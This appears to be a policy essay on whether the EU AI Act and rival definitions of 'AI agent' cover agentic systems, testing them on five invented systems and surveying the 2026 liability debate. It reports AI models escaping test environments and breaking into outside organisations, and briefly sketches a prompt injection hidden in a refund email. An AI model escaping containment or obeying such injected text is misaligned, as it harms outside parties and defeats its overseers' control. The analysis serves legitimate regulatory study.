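| Varying levels of autonomy | Acts with some independence from people | Meets it, even if a person approves each action |
| Possible adaptiveness after deployment | Can learn in use, but doesn't have to | Qualifies with or without it |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer encoded or that its behaviour reveals | Meets it |
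| Inference | Derives outputs by AI techniques, not only by rules that people wrote | Meets it, because the model learned from data |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Meets it |
| Influence on an environment | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Meets it |

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets a very low threshold. The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that waits for a person to supply its input still qualifies if it then generates an output that nobody exactly specified. Ordinary chatbots therefore meet this threshold, as did the shop's refund program in January, when an employee approved every refund. Dropping that approval in June made the program more autonomous but didn't change its status under Article 3(1). The level of autonomy matters more when a provider plans human oversight,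 where the Commission calls it an important consideration.

The inference requirement excludes far more software. The Commission leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, such as a database that finds last month's customers, and chess programs that use classical search methods. A plain thermostat and a simple order-confirmation program would fail for the same reason, although the thermostat is an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense and the order-confirmation program is an "electronic agent" under US law. The boundary is less clear for expert systems. The guidelines count early medical ones as AI because they reason from encoded knowledge, but also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems".

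### Is every agent an AI system?

Nannini and colleagues think that an AI agent satisfies every element of the definition. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in November 2025 that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, and asked the Commission to clarify its position, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already given its first views. MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* reports Virkkunen's position that the Act covers agents "mainly" because they have elements of general-purpose AI systems, and that its transparency requirements also apply.

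Lagodinsky's doubt has some basis, because Article 3(1) doesn't include actions in its list of outputs. But the list begins with "such as", so it isn't exhaustive. The guidelines also describe a decision as a process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention, which fits a refund payment well. A tool call is itself text that a model has generated.

An agent built on a language model is therefore almost certainly an AI system. The same isn't true of everything official bodies call an agent, because the ICO's broad definition also covers software that only follows fixed rules.

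### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry in its online FAQ, reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and, based on that processing, carry out actions that may affect the environment. The Commission gives a function call as an example of an action. This wording doesn't require planning, a loop or a minimum number of steps, so a program that makes a single tool call would qualify. No duty depends on the wording, so its breadth does little harm.

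The Commission writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system. It says it can't be more precise because people use "agent" for different kinds of artefact and the law doesn't define it. It still concludes that the Act's two existing definitions are enough to cover agents.

The Act sets three kinds of rules for AI systems. It bans certain practices, and the Commission considers two of these bans particularly relevant to agents: those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Developers may need to design safeguards against both. Transparency rules apply if an agent interacts with people or generates content, so a customer has to know that the assistant handling a refund is software. The high-risk rules are the most demanding, and include requirements for risk management, logs, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

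An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. In April 2026 the European Commission's FAQ still gave 2 August 2026 as their starting date, but the EU's member states gave final approval to the amendment on 29 June. These dates now apply:

| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices, including manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
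| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth prohibited practice, on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in listed areas such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

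The ninth prohibition, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview attributes to the same amendment, has no special connection with agents.

The Act places few or no requirements on most AI systems, and when the Commission proposed it, it estimated that 85% would face none. Which rules apply to an agent depends mainly on what people use it for. Nannini and colleagues compare a customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds with a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants. Both may run the same kind of loop, but only the recruitment agent is high-risk. The service agent mainly has to comply with the transparency rules and data-protection law, unless a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. The transparency rules are the same whether or not an employee checks the refunds.

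### Autonomy and tools in Annex XIII

Agentic properties matter more legally in the rules for models. Some general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" in the Act's terms: their capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and the effects could spread widely. Their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks.

A model can enter this category in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Second, the European Commission can designate a model using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission writes that such factors "can be decisive".

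A provider can estimate training compute before training begins, without having to define an agent. But compute is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. Suppose a model is trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold, and tests show that it can work alone for days with a web browser and a payment account. The presumption wouldn't apply, though the Commission could still designate the model. A model trained with twice as much compute would be above the threshold even if it could barely use a tool.

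Designation can therefore cover capable agents that the compute threshold misses, but an official must weigh the evidence, and Annex XIII sets no level of autonomy or number of tools. The tool criterion is also hard to apply to a model, because each product's developer chooses the tools. It makes most sense if the Commission considers the tools that a model can use well, or those that the provider supplies with the model.

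### What the code of practice adds

The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models explains in more detail how providers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Providers may also show compliance in other ways.

The chapter on safety and security requires providers who follow it to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk:

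- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks that a model's capabilities could create. The sources of risk they consider include learning after deployment and collusion with other AI systems.

Of the code's rules, those on testing are the most directly relevant to agents. Providers have to test a model in ways that bring out its full capabilities, including inside a larger system with tools and a scaffold. Testing it on single questions isn't enough if people will use it to pursue goals over many steps. As the CORE-Bench results showed, a provider could badly underestimate a model by testing it only with a weak scaffold.

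Providers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty and improvements in capability. If it isn't, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The code gives weight to autonomy and tools but sets no threshold for either, and it leaves much of the judgment to the company that wants to release the model.

### When the user sets the goal

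Whether an AI system is high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. This definition is easy to apply to a program that only scores exams, but much harder to apply to an agent that accepts any request a user types. The Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish a system's objectives, such as answering questions accurately, from its intended purpose, such as helping one department with particular tasks, but the user of a general agent largely supplies both.

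For example, a company might sell an office assistant that handles email, spreadsheets and scheduling, and a manager might ask it to read 40 job applications and reject the weakest 30. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, but the provider never advertised the assistant for recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by how it describes the product, or whether authorities may look at how people use it.

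Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 partly answer this question. They treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other material indicates that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The office assistant's provider would therefore have to exclude recruitment consistently, and couldn't rely on a disclaimer if its instructions explained how to sort job applications.

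This closes an obvious loophole, but it regulates a provider's documents more than its agent's behaviour. A provider could exclude recruitment in all its documents and still sell an assistant that ranks job applicants on request. The provider could also make it refuse such requests, which would limit the assistant's behaviour too.

### When someone else adds the tools

The Act divides responsibility among the provider of a model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer that uses the system under its own authority. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately and often have different providers. A company that builds an agent by connecting another company's model to a payment service is the agent's provider under the Act, but would be a system deployer under the definitions in OpenAI's 2023 paper.

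The split is harder to manage when a customer adds tools to a finished agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the model provider can't foresee every risk from a particular set of tools. The customer knows the setting better but usually has less expertise, and needs information from the companies further up the supply chain.

Under the amended Article 25(2), a company becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

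This test depends on purpose, so adding a tool doesn't trigger it by itself. If the shop connects its refund program to its bank account, the program can now lose the shop's money without human involvement, but its purpose is still to handle refunds, so the shop remains a deployer. If the shop connects the office assistant to its recruitment records and has it reject applicants, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The shop would then most need the seller's help, but a seller that has excluded recruitment doesn't have to provide any.

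### Do the existing rules suit agents?

Nannini and colleagues make the best case for the Act's approach. They argue that an agent's internal design matters less than where it operates, what external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A draft standard on risk management also requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. The law firm Steptoe agrees that classification depends on use and context, and advises companies to define an agent's purpose early. By this reasoning, a legal definition of an agent would add little and would create another boundary to dispute.

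Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but think its duties suit older kinds of AI. In their view, the Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear limits when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a distinct role, and agents fit all three poorly. High-risk systems must also be accurate, which requires a standard for a correct output. Such a standard exists for recognising images but not for many of the tasks people give to agents.

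The paper opens with an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single wrong answer caused these losses, so an accuracy figure would do little to explain them. But running a vending machine is probably not a high-risk use, so the Act's accuracy requirement wouldn't apply, and the example illustrates uneven performance better than a failure of the Act.

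The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nannini and colleagues also find that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Small changes that a provider planned for are acceptable, but a substantial modification can require a new assessment, and a provider that can't trace the changes can't tell which kind has occurred. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Neither argument can be compared with enforcement yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

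There is therefore a strong case that existing law covers agents, but a weaker case that its duties work for them. Rewriting Article 3(1) to mention agents wouldn't fix the duties, which need better tests of performance over many steps and clearer rules about who must act when someone adds a tool.

### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first major enforcement cases concern a different limit on the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and accessed three outside organisations. Both incidents involved what the code of practice calls cyber offence and, arguably, loss of control.

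Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In October, its AI Office sent requests for information to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in its first requests to providers of the most advanced models, the Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

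*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Some lawyers doubted that these rules applied at all, because the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped from a test.

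An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes the official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't establish that a model enters the market or service by escaping.

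There are two other ways around the exemption. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The second comes from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this account and adds that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

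None of these arguments depends on whether the systems were agents. Suppose a coding agent already on sale in the EU had broken into Hugging Face while working for a customer. It could have had the same model, tools and autonomy as the agent in the test, and would have met the same definitions. But its provider couldn't have argued that the incident happened during development, and the Commission could have immediately asked whether the provider had assessed the risk properly.

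## What each definition would catch, and what follows if a rule adopts it

The Commission can pursue these companies without defining an agent. If a legislature instead wrote a duty for "agents" or "agentic AI", the duty's reach would depend on whose definition it borrowed. Five invented systems help to compare the main candidates:

- A, the welding robot, joins car doors along a path that an engineer programmed. It uses no AI model.
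- B, the search chatbot, answers questions. It can search the web, read the results and search again before it replies, but it can't change anything outside the conversation.
- C, the refund chain, handles a shop's customer emails. One model call extracts the order number and the complaint, another decides whether the refund policy covers the case, and ordinary code then pays. The order of the steps never changes, and nobody approves the payments.
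- D, the supervised coding agent, runs in an agent loop. It reads files and plans its work alone, but a developer must approve every write, meaning every change it makes to a file or a database.
- E, the unsupervised coding agent, is the same product with the same model and the same loop. Its owner has switched approvals off and connected it to the company's live customer database.

### Five systems and five definitions

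Chan and colleagues and OpenAI use graded definitions, so their columns give a rough degree of agency or agenticness. The column for the 2025 AI Agent Index covers only the Index's four agency conditions and leaves out practical ones such as public availability.

| System | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | Anthropic, 2024 | Staufer and colleagues (2025 Index) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
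| A. Welding robot | Little: it acts directly, but an engineer specified how | Little: it has one simple goal and can't adapt | Neither workflow nor agent: it has no language model | Out: it does one narrow task | Not an AI agent: it doesn't adapt |
| B. Search chatbot | Some: it chooses its searches, but people decide whether to act on its answers | Some: it handles many kinds of question and revises its searches | Agent: the model chooses each search | Out: it has no write access | Doubtful: it uses a tool but hardly affects its surroundings |
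| C. Refund chain | Some: it acts directly but plans nothing | Little to some: it works alone, but on one simple goal | Workflow: the code fixes the steps | Out: it doesn't choose its tools and does one narrow task | Probably an AI agent: it acts alone and copes with varied emails |
| D. Supervised coding agent | Considerable: it works out how to do the task, but a person approves each change | Considerable: its goals are complex, but it depends on approval | Agent: the model chooses each step | Probably in: sharing control with a user is enough | AI agent |
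| E. Unsupervised coding agent | Most of the five: it also acts directly | Most of the five, if it is reliable | Agent: the model chooses each step | In | AI agent |

Assessors could reasonably dispute some of these entries. For example, Staufer and colleagues require agents to "make consequential decisions without continuous user input", which seems to exclude an agent that needs approval for every change. But they also accept a level of autonomy at which user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and the supervised coding agent reaches that level. Either coding agent would fail the index's separate requirement that agents be general-purpose if it could only write code.

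The search chatbot has some agenticness because Shavit and colleagues treat this kind of searching as a benefit of agenticness. They suggest that a model may answer more accurately if it browses the internet by itself and revises its queries based on what it finds. The OECD's other term, "agentic AI", normally means several coordinated agents, so it fits none of the five.

### Why the refund chain divides the definitions

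A legislature that adopted Anthropic's definition of an agent would regulate the search chatbot, which can't change anything, but not the refund chain, which pays out money. If it adopted Anthropic's broader term, "agentic systems", it would regulate both.

The definitions classify the refund chain differently because they serve different purposes. Schluntz and Zhang wanted to help developers choose a design, so they asked whether the code or the model decides the next step. Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harm, so they asked, among other things, whether a person stands between the system's output and its effect on the world.

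A fixed order of steps does reduce the risk of unexpected actions. The shop knows that the refund chain can only pay or not pay in response to an email. The chain can't write to a supplier or delete a file, as an agent with the right tools could.

But a fixed order doesn't limit how often the chain makes mistakes. If it handles 2,000 emails a day and wrongly pays 1% of them, it makes 20 wrong payments a day until somebody checks the accounts. It is also open to prompt injection. A customer could hide an instruction in an email telling the model to treat the claim as valid, and the model's answer decides whether the payment goes ahead.

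A rule could therefore reasonably exempt the refund chain if it is meant to prevent unforeseen kinds of behaviour, but not if it is meant to prevent wrongful payments.

### One agent under two settings

Anthropic's definition and the index's conditions each put the two coding agents in the same class. Chan and colleagues would score the unsupervised agent higher on directness, and OpenAI would score it higher on independent execution if it works reliably.

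The OECD's definition of an AI agent covers both the supervised and the unsupervised agent, but the OECD's levels of action autonomy distinguish them. On the scale reported in PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the supervised agent has low action autonomy for its changes because they need approval. The unsupervised agent has high action autonomy, or medium if somebody is watching and can stop it. A law would have to adopt the levels as well as the definition to treat the two differently.

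The owner changed both the approvals and the agent's access between these settings. If the owner had switched approvals off but given the agent only a test copy of the database, it would be as autonomous as the unsupervised agent, but its mistakes would do little damage. One careless approval could destroy customers' records if the owner had kept approvals on and connected the live database. A rule based only on autonomy would be stricter with the agent using the test copy than with the one using the live database.

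### Autonomy as the trigger

A law that required a log of every action an AI system takes without a person's approval would cover the refund chain and the unsupervised coding agent, as it should. It would also cover a spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder and the search chatbot, whose searches nobody approves. If the law weren't limited to AI, it would cover the welding robot too. For the supervised coding agent, it would require a log of the files the agent reads without asking, but not of the changes a developer approves. Exempting those changes makes sense only if the developer examines them.

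A company could avoid the duty by adding approvals that involve little review. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly, and they ask how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". If the shop gave one employee all 2,000 refund decisions in an eight-hour shift, the employee would have 14.4 seconds for each, even with no breaks. The refund chain would no longer count as acting without approval, but it would have hardly any more supervision than before.

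An inspector could easily confirm from the settings and approval times that an approval step exists, but it would be harder to tell whether anybody read the requests. The inspector could compare the time spent on each request with its length, or insert obviously wrong requests and count how many the employee approves. A law could also set a minimum review time, a possibility that Shavit and colleagues raise, but an employee could wait that long without reading anything.

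Public documents wouldn't be enough for such an inspection. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries on the 30 products in the 2025 index. Inspectors would need legal power to see settings and logs, and enough staff to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the level of government resourcing as one reason the EU AI Act can be ill-suited to agents. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would move some of the work to outside bodies, but those bodies would still need a reliable way to measure autonomy.

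The duty would fall most naturally on whoever switches the approvals off, usually the company using the product. The developer decides whether the switch exists and chooses its default setting, but may never learn that a customer has changed it. A law could therefore require the developer to make the product record such changes, and the customer to keep the log.

### Goal complexity as the trigger

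A duty on systems that can pursue complex goals would cover both coding agents but not the refund chain, because deciding on a refund is simple. It might also cover the search chatbot, since OpenAI's definition of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

A duty triggered by goal complexity would be hard to write into law. Shavit and colleagues note that a goal may include target levels of reliability, speed and safety. Reconciling a company's accounts with no errors is therefore a more complex goal than reconciling them with a few, even for the same program. If two customers bought identical copies but required different levels of accuracy, the duty could apply to only one of them.

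The user's wording causes a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective. If legal coverage depended only on the goals people set, an assistant could become subject to the law when a user typed that phrase. If it depended on every goal the assistant could pursue, the law would cover nearly all general-purpose assistants.

A company could also divide one agent into several simpler ones. One might collect invoices, another match them to orders and a third pay them, so that none has a complex goal by itself. The OECD's definition of agentic AI would help a rule cover this arrangement, because it applies to coordinated agents as a whole.

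If a rule defined agentic AI by goal complexity, inspectors would have to test what a system can do. The scaffold can greatly change the result, so a company that wanted a low score would have a reason to submit its product with a weak one. The model's developer is best placed to do the testing, because it largely determines the model's capabilities and can test them before release. A shop that buys a finished product has neither the skills nor the access to do this. Goal complexity is therefore more useful for deciding which models a developer must test than for deciding which systems a shop must supervise.

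### Tool access as the trigger

A law could apply to any AI system with a tool that spends money, changes live records or contacts outsiders. This would cover the unsupervised coding agent and exempt the search chatbot. It might not cover the refund chain, even though it pays out money, because the chain's models have no tools. They return text and ordinary code makes the payment, so the shop could truthfully say that its AI has no access to the bank account.

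Other companies could copy this design to avoid the duty. A better rule would apply whenever a model's output determines that a payment happens, regardless of which software sends the money.

A law that lists specific tools would miss agents that can do the same things with general-purpose ones. An agent with a browser logged in to a bank's website can make payments without a payment tool, and an agent that can run any command can do whatever its user account allows. The law would also need to cover reading, since a system can expose private messages without changing anything.

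The trigger could cover too much if it ignored what the tool can reach, since some tools might have access only to an empty folder. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether permission counts when each use needs approval. If it does, the trigger would cover the supervised coding agent as soon as somebody connects it to the live database. This seems right for a duty to keep backups, though perhaps not for a duty to have a second person check each change.

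An inspector could check tool access more easily than the other properties. Companies can produce lists of accounts, permissions and past access, which they have their own security reasons to keep. Osmond and Jego recommend that regulators concentrate on such engineering decisions. But a list of permissions records what the owner meant to allow, which may be less than the agent can reach. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. Osmond and Jego therefore go too far when they write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, its tool permissions and the program around it.

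The duty would fall on whoever grants the access. Osmond and Jego give the example of a company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. That company has changed what the system can do, and the model's developer may not know. Responsibility is less clear for a hosted product, where one company builds the connection to a bank and the customer turns it on. The builder could be responsible for limiting what the connection allows, and the customer for deciding which account to expose.

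### Long horizon as the trigger

Lawmakers who wanted a law to apply to long tasks would have to choose how to measure length. They could use the system's running time, the number of steps it takes, or the time a person would need for the same work, which is METR's measure. A law based on running time would cover a program that spends all night making backups. One based on steps would cover the search chatbot whenever it needed 40 searches to answer a question. One based on METR's measure would cover even a capable model that nobody had connected to anything.

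All three measures would miss the refund chain, which handles each email in a few steps and a few seconds. Running time and the number of steps would also miss an unsupervised coding agent that deleted the customer database in its first minute.

The obvious way for a company to avoid such a rule is to split a task into shorter sessions. If the duty began after eight hours, the company could stop its agent after seven, have it save notes on its progress and start a new session from those notes. This would take little extra work, because some agents already keep a memory between sessions and start work on a schedule.

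US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. A law on agents could likewise add together all sessions that serve the same goal. But an inspector would have to prove that the sessions belonged together, and when Anthropic studied how its own customers used agents, it couldn't reliably group their requests into sessions.

Shavit and colleagues suggest instead that deployers can make an agent "time out" at intervals until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. An inspector could check this from the log without judging how long or difficult the task was. A company could still satisfy the requirement with a careless approval every few hours, but it couldn't avoid the requirement by splitting the task if the clock kept running between sessions.

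It also matters whether the law defines "long-horizon systems" by how long a task a model can complete, which developers determine, or by how long it is left running, which customers decide. A single duty based on that term would leave it unclear which of them had to comply.

### Is autonomy a change of structure?

Osmond and Jego would object to treating autonomy as varying between settings. They hold that a model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools in a loop, which they regard as a difference in kind. Under their definition, a chatbot with no loop and no tools doesn't become an agent when it runs without human involvement.

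They therefore criticize the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework and a 2020 Singapore framework for treating autonomy as a scale. They argue that such a scale distinguishes a chatbot from an agent only by how much people are involved.

Osmond and Jego also warn against high cut-offs. If regulators count only Levels 4 and 5 on a scale of autonomy as agentic AI, they create a "*de facto* safe harbour" for Level 3. In Osmond and Jego's account, a Level 3 agent uses a single model to plan and carry out several steps but doesn't persist afterwards. A company could avoid the rule by staying at that level, even though its agents would have the loop and the tools that Osmond and Jego consider the source of the risk.

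The warning is reasonable but hypothetical, because the paper doesn't show that any of the eleven frameworks it surveys sets such a cut-off. The European Data Protection Supervisor comes closest by reserving "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, but no duty depends on that definition.

A law based on structure would treat the two coding agents alike because they have the same loop, even though one can't change a file without a developer's approval and the other can erase customers' records overnight.

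Osmond and Jego's own account of autonomy also allows for degrees. They describe it as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the function call. By that description, only the unsupervised agent is autonomous when it edits a file. But the owner could remove confirmation from the supervised agent gradually. It already reads files without asking, and the owner might next stop requiring approval for changes to test files, then to the whole project, and finally to the live database. Each step would increase the agent's autonomy without changing its structure. Their proposed definition of agentic AI also allows for degrees, because it refers to "minimal human intervention", and intervention can be more or less minimal.

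They could reply that the owner changed only the permissions and the confirmation rules, which are what they want regulators to examine. This is a good reply, because the loop explains why a model can act at all, but the settings determine how far it can go. But they would then be conceding that a regulator has to compare settings, which differ by degree in how much money an agent can spend, whose data it can change and which actions need confirmation.

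The refund chain is a further problem for a structural definition because it has no loop. It would therefore have its own safe harbour, while the search chatbot would fall under the rule. Every cut-off, whether a level of autonomy or a type of design, leaves some systems just outside it, so lawmakers should ask how much harm those systems can do.

### Regulating actions instead of agents

A law can avoid the word "agent" by naming the actions that trigger a duty. For example, it could apply to anyone who lets an AI model's output determine a payment or a change to records about other people, and require them to log each action, limit its size and keep a way to reverse it.

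The refund chain would have to comply from its first payment. Each coding agent would have to comply once connected to the customer database, but not while it worked only on its owner's code. The welding robot and the search chatbot would be exempt. A company couldn't avoid the duty by adding a nominal approval, because the duty applies with or without approval. Nor could it avoid the duty by splitting a task, because each action counts. It also makes no difference whether the model or ordinary code sends the money.

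Lawmakers could still require approval for some actions. Shavit and colleagues advise that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those approved in advance. A developer can usually undo a code change because earlier versions are saved, so a log may be enough. Deleting records that have no backup should need approval first.

Nannini and colleagues also advise considering what an agent does before how it is designed when applying existing EU law, because most agents share the same basic design. A coding agent, for example, may fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, if its code ends up in such a product. An accounting agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

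Dunlop, Pan and colleagues take a middle position in *AI Agents & Liability*. They argue that the lack of an agreed definition has held back concrete analysis of the legal problems, and they prefer to study agents' properties rather than look for the point at which a system becomes an agent. Properties can help lawmakers foresee harm, but as the four triggers show, it is much harder to make a duty depend on them.

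Much existing law already regulates activities, whoever or whatever performs them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) examines such laws for online platforms, data protection and financial services, which were written on the assumption that people control the activity. According to the paper, this causes no difficulty when an AI system does what its user wanted and expected, but it does when the system unexpectedly does something that would break the rules if a person did it. If a bank's software gives a customer unsuitable advice, the rules for banks still apply, so nobody has to define an agent, but a court may have to decide whether the bank is responsible for advice it neither wanted nor foresaw.

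This approach would require even a bakery that used a model to approve €4 refunds to keep a log. Lawmakers could exempt small payments, but then companies might split large ones to qualify. The law would also miss harmful actions that nobody had thought to list, as well as harmless actions that can be harmful in combination, as when an agent looks up a person's employer, gym and holiday dates on three public websites and gives the information to a burglar.

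The break-ins of 2026 are even harder to cover, because the companies had not chosen to let their models enter other firms' systems, so a duty on people who "let" a model act might not apply. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when no person picked the target. Rules for testing powerful models are still necessary, and goal complexity is a better trigger for them than a list of permitted actions.

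### The liability debate of 2026

The break-ins also made it more urgent to decide who pays for such harm. Stan reported in August that the law had no clear answer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argued that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. It predicted that lawsuits would be one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term because federal legislation was moving slowly.

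Legal writers disagree about how much the law has to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI is less disruptive to the law than people assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he wants targeted refinements to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, and thinks AI creates distinctive problems only when systems are complex or benefit third parties. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, is less satisfied with current law and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps, especially for model developers.

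*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two ways to hold those developers liable. A victim could claim that the product was defectively designed, or a court could make a company give up profits it had earned unjustly at other people's expense. The paper adds that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

Neither route requires a court to decide whether the software was an agent, and neither does California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that similarly concludes that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

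The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, doesn't need a definition of an agent either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the directive treats software and AI systems as products. Producers are liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that arise from what a system learned after deployment. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

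The directive compensates only individuals, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. If the unsupervised coding agent erased a company's customer database, the company would have to rely on its contract with the seller or prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025.

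In India, the dispute is over whether software counts as a "product". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 refers to goods and substances, wording that has not so far extended to software. A legal definition of an agent would not help Indian consumers until that question was settled.

A system's autonomy can still affect who is liable for harm. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort law on AI depends on how far the user controls the output and what the developer could foresee. The analysis focuses mainly on the user for ordinary generative AI, but entirely on what the manufacturer could foresee for a fully autonomous system.

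This works fairly well for the supervised coding agent, because the developer who approved a harmful change is an obvious defendant. It is too simple for the unsupervised one. Its owner chose to turn off approvals and connect the live database, and shouldn't escape responsibility by doing so. The manufacturer can't easily claim surprise, since it supplied the option to turn approvals off. A court would want to know who changed which setting, when, and what warnings they had received. Calling the system an agent would not help the court decide who was responsible, because that would depend on how much control each party had.

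The liability debate therefore supports doing without a definition more strongly for compensation than for prevention, because a court can weigh all the facts of an accident after it has happened, while a shop has to know beforehand whether it must keep a log.

Srinivasan (2026) connects the two by calling on policymakers to require AI systems' actions to be traceable before harm forces courts to improvise. She observes that the current debate assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. Tracing matters most when that assumption fails, for example when several companies supply parts of an agent and a customer adds the last tool. A traceability law would need to specify which actions it covers, and payments and changes to other people's records would be a practical start. If the refund chain and the unsupervised coding agent both recorded every such action, along with the settings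 in force and the person who last changed them, a court could assign responsibility without deciding whether either was an agent.
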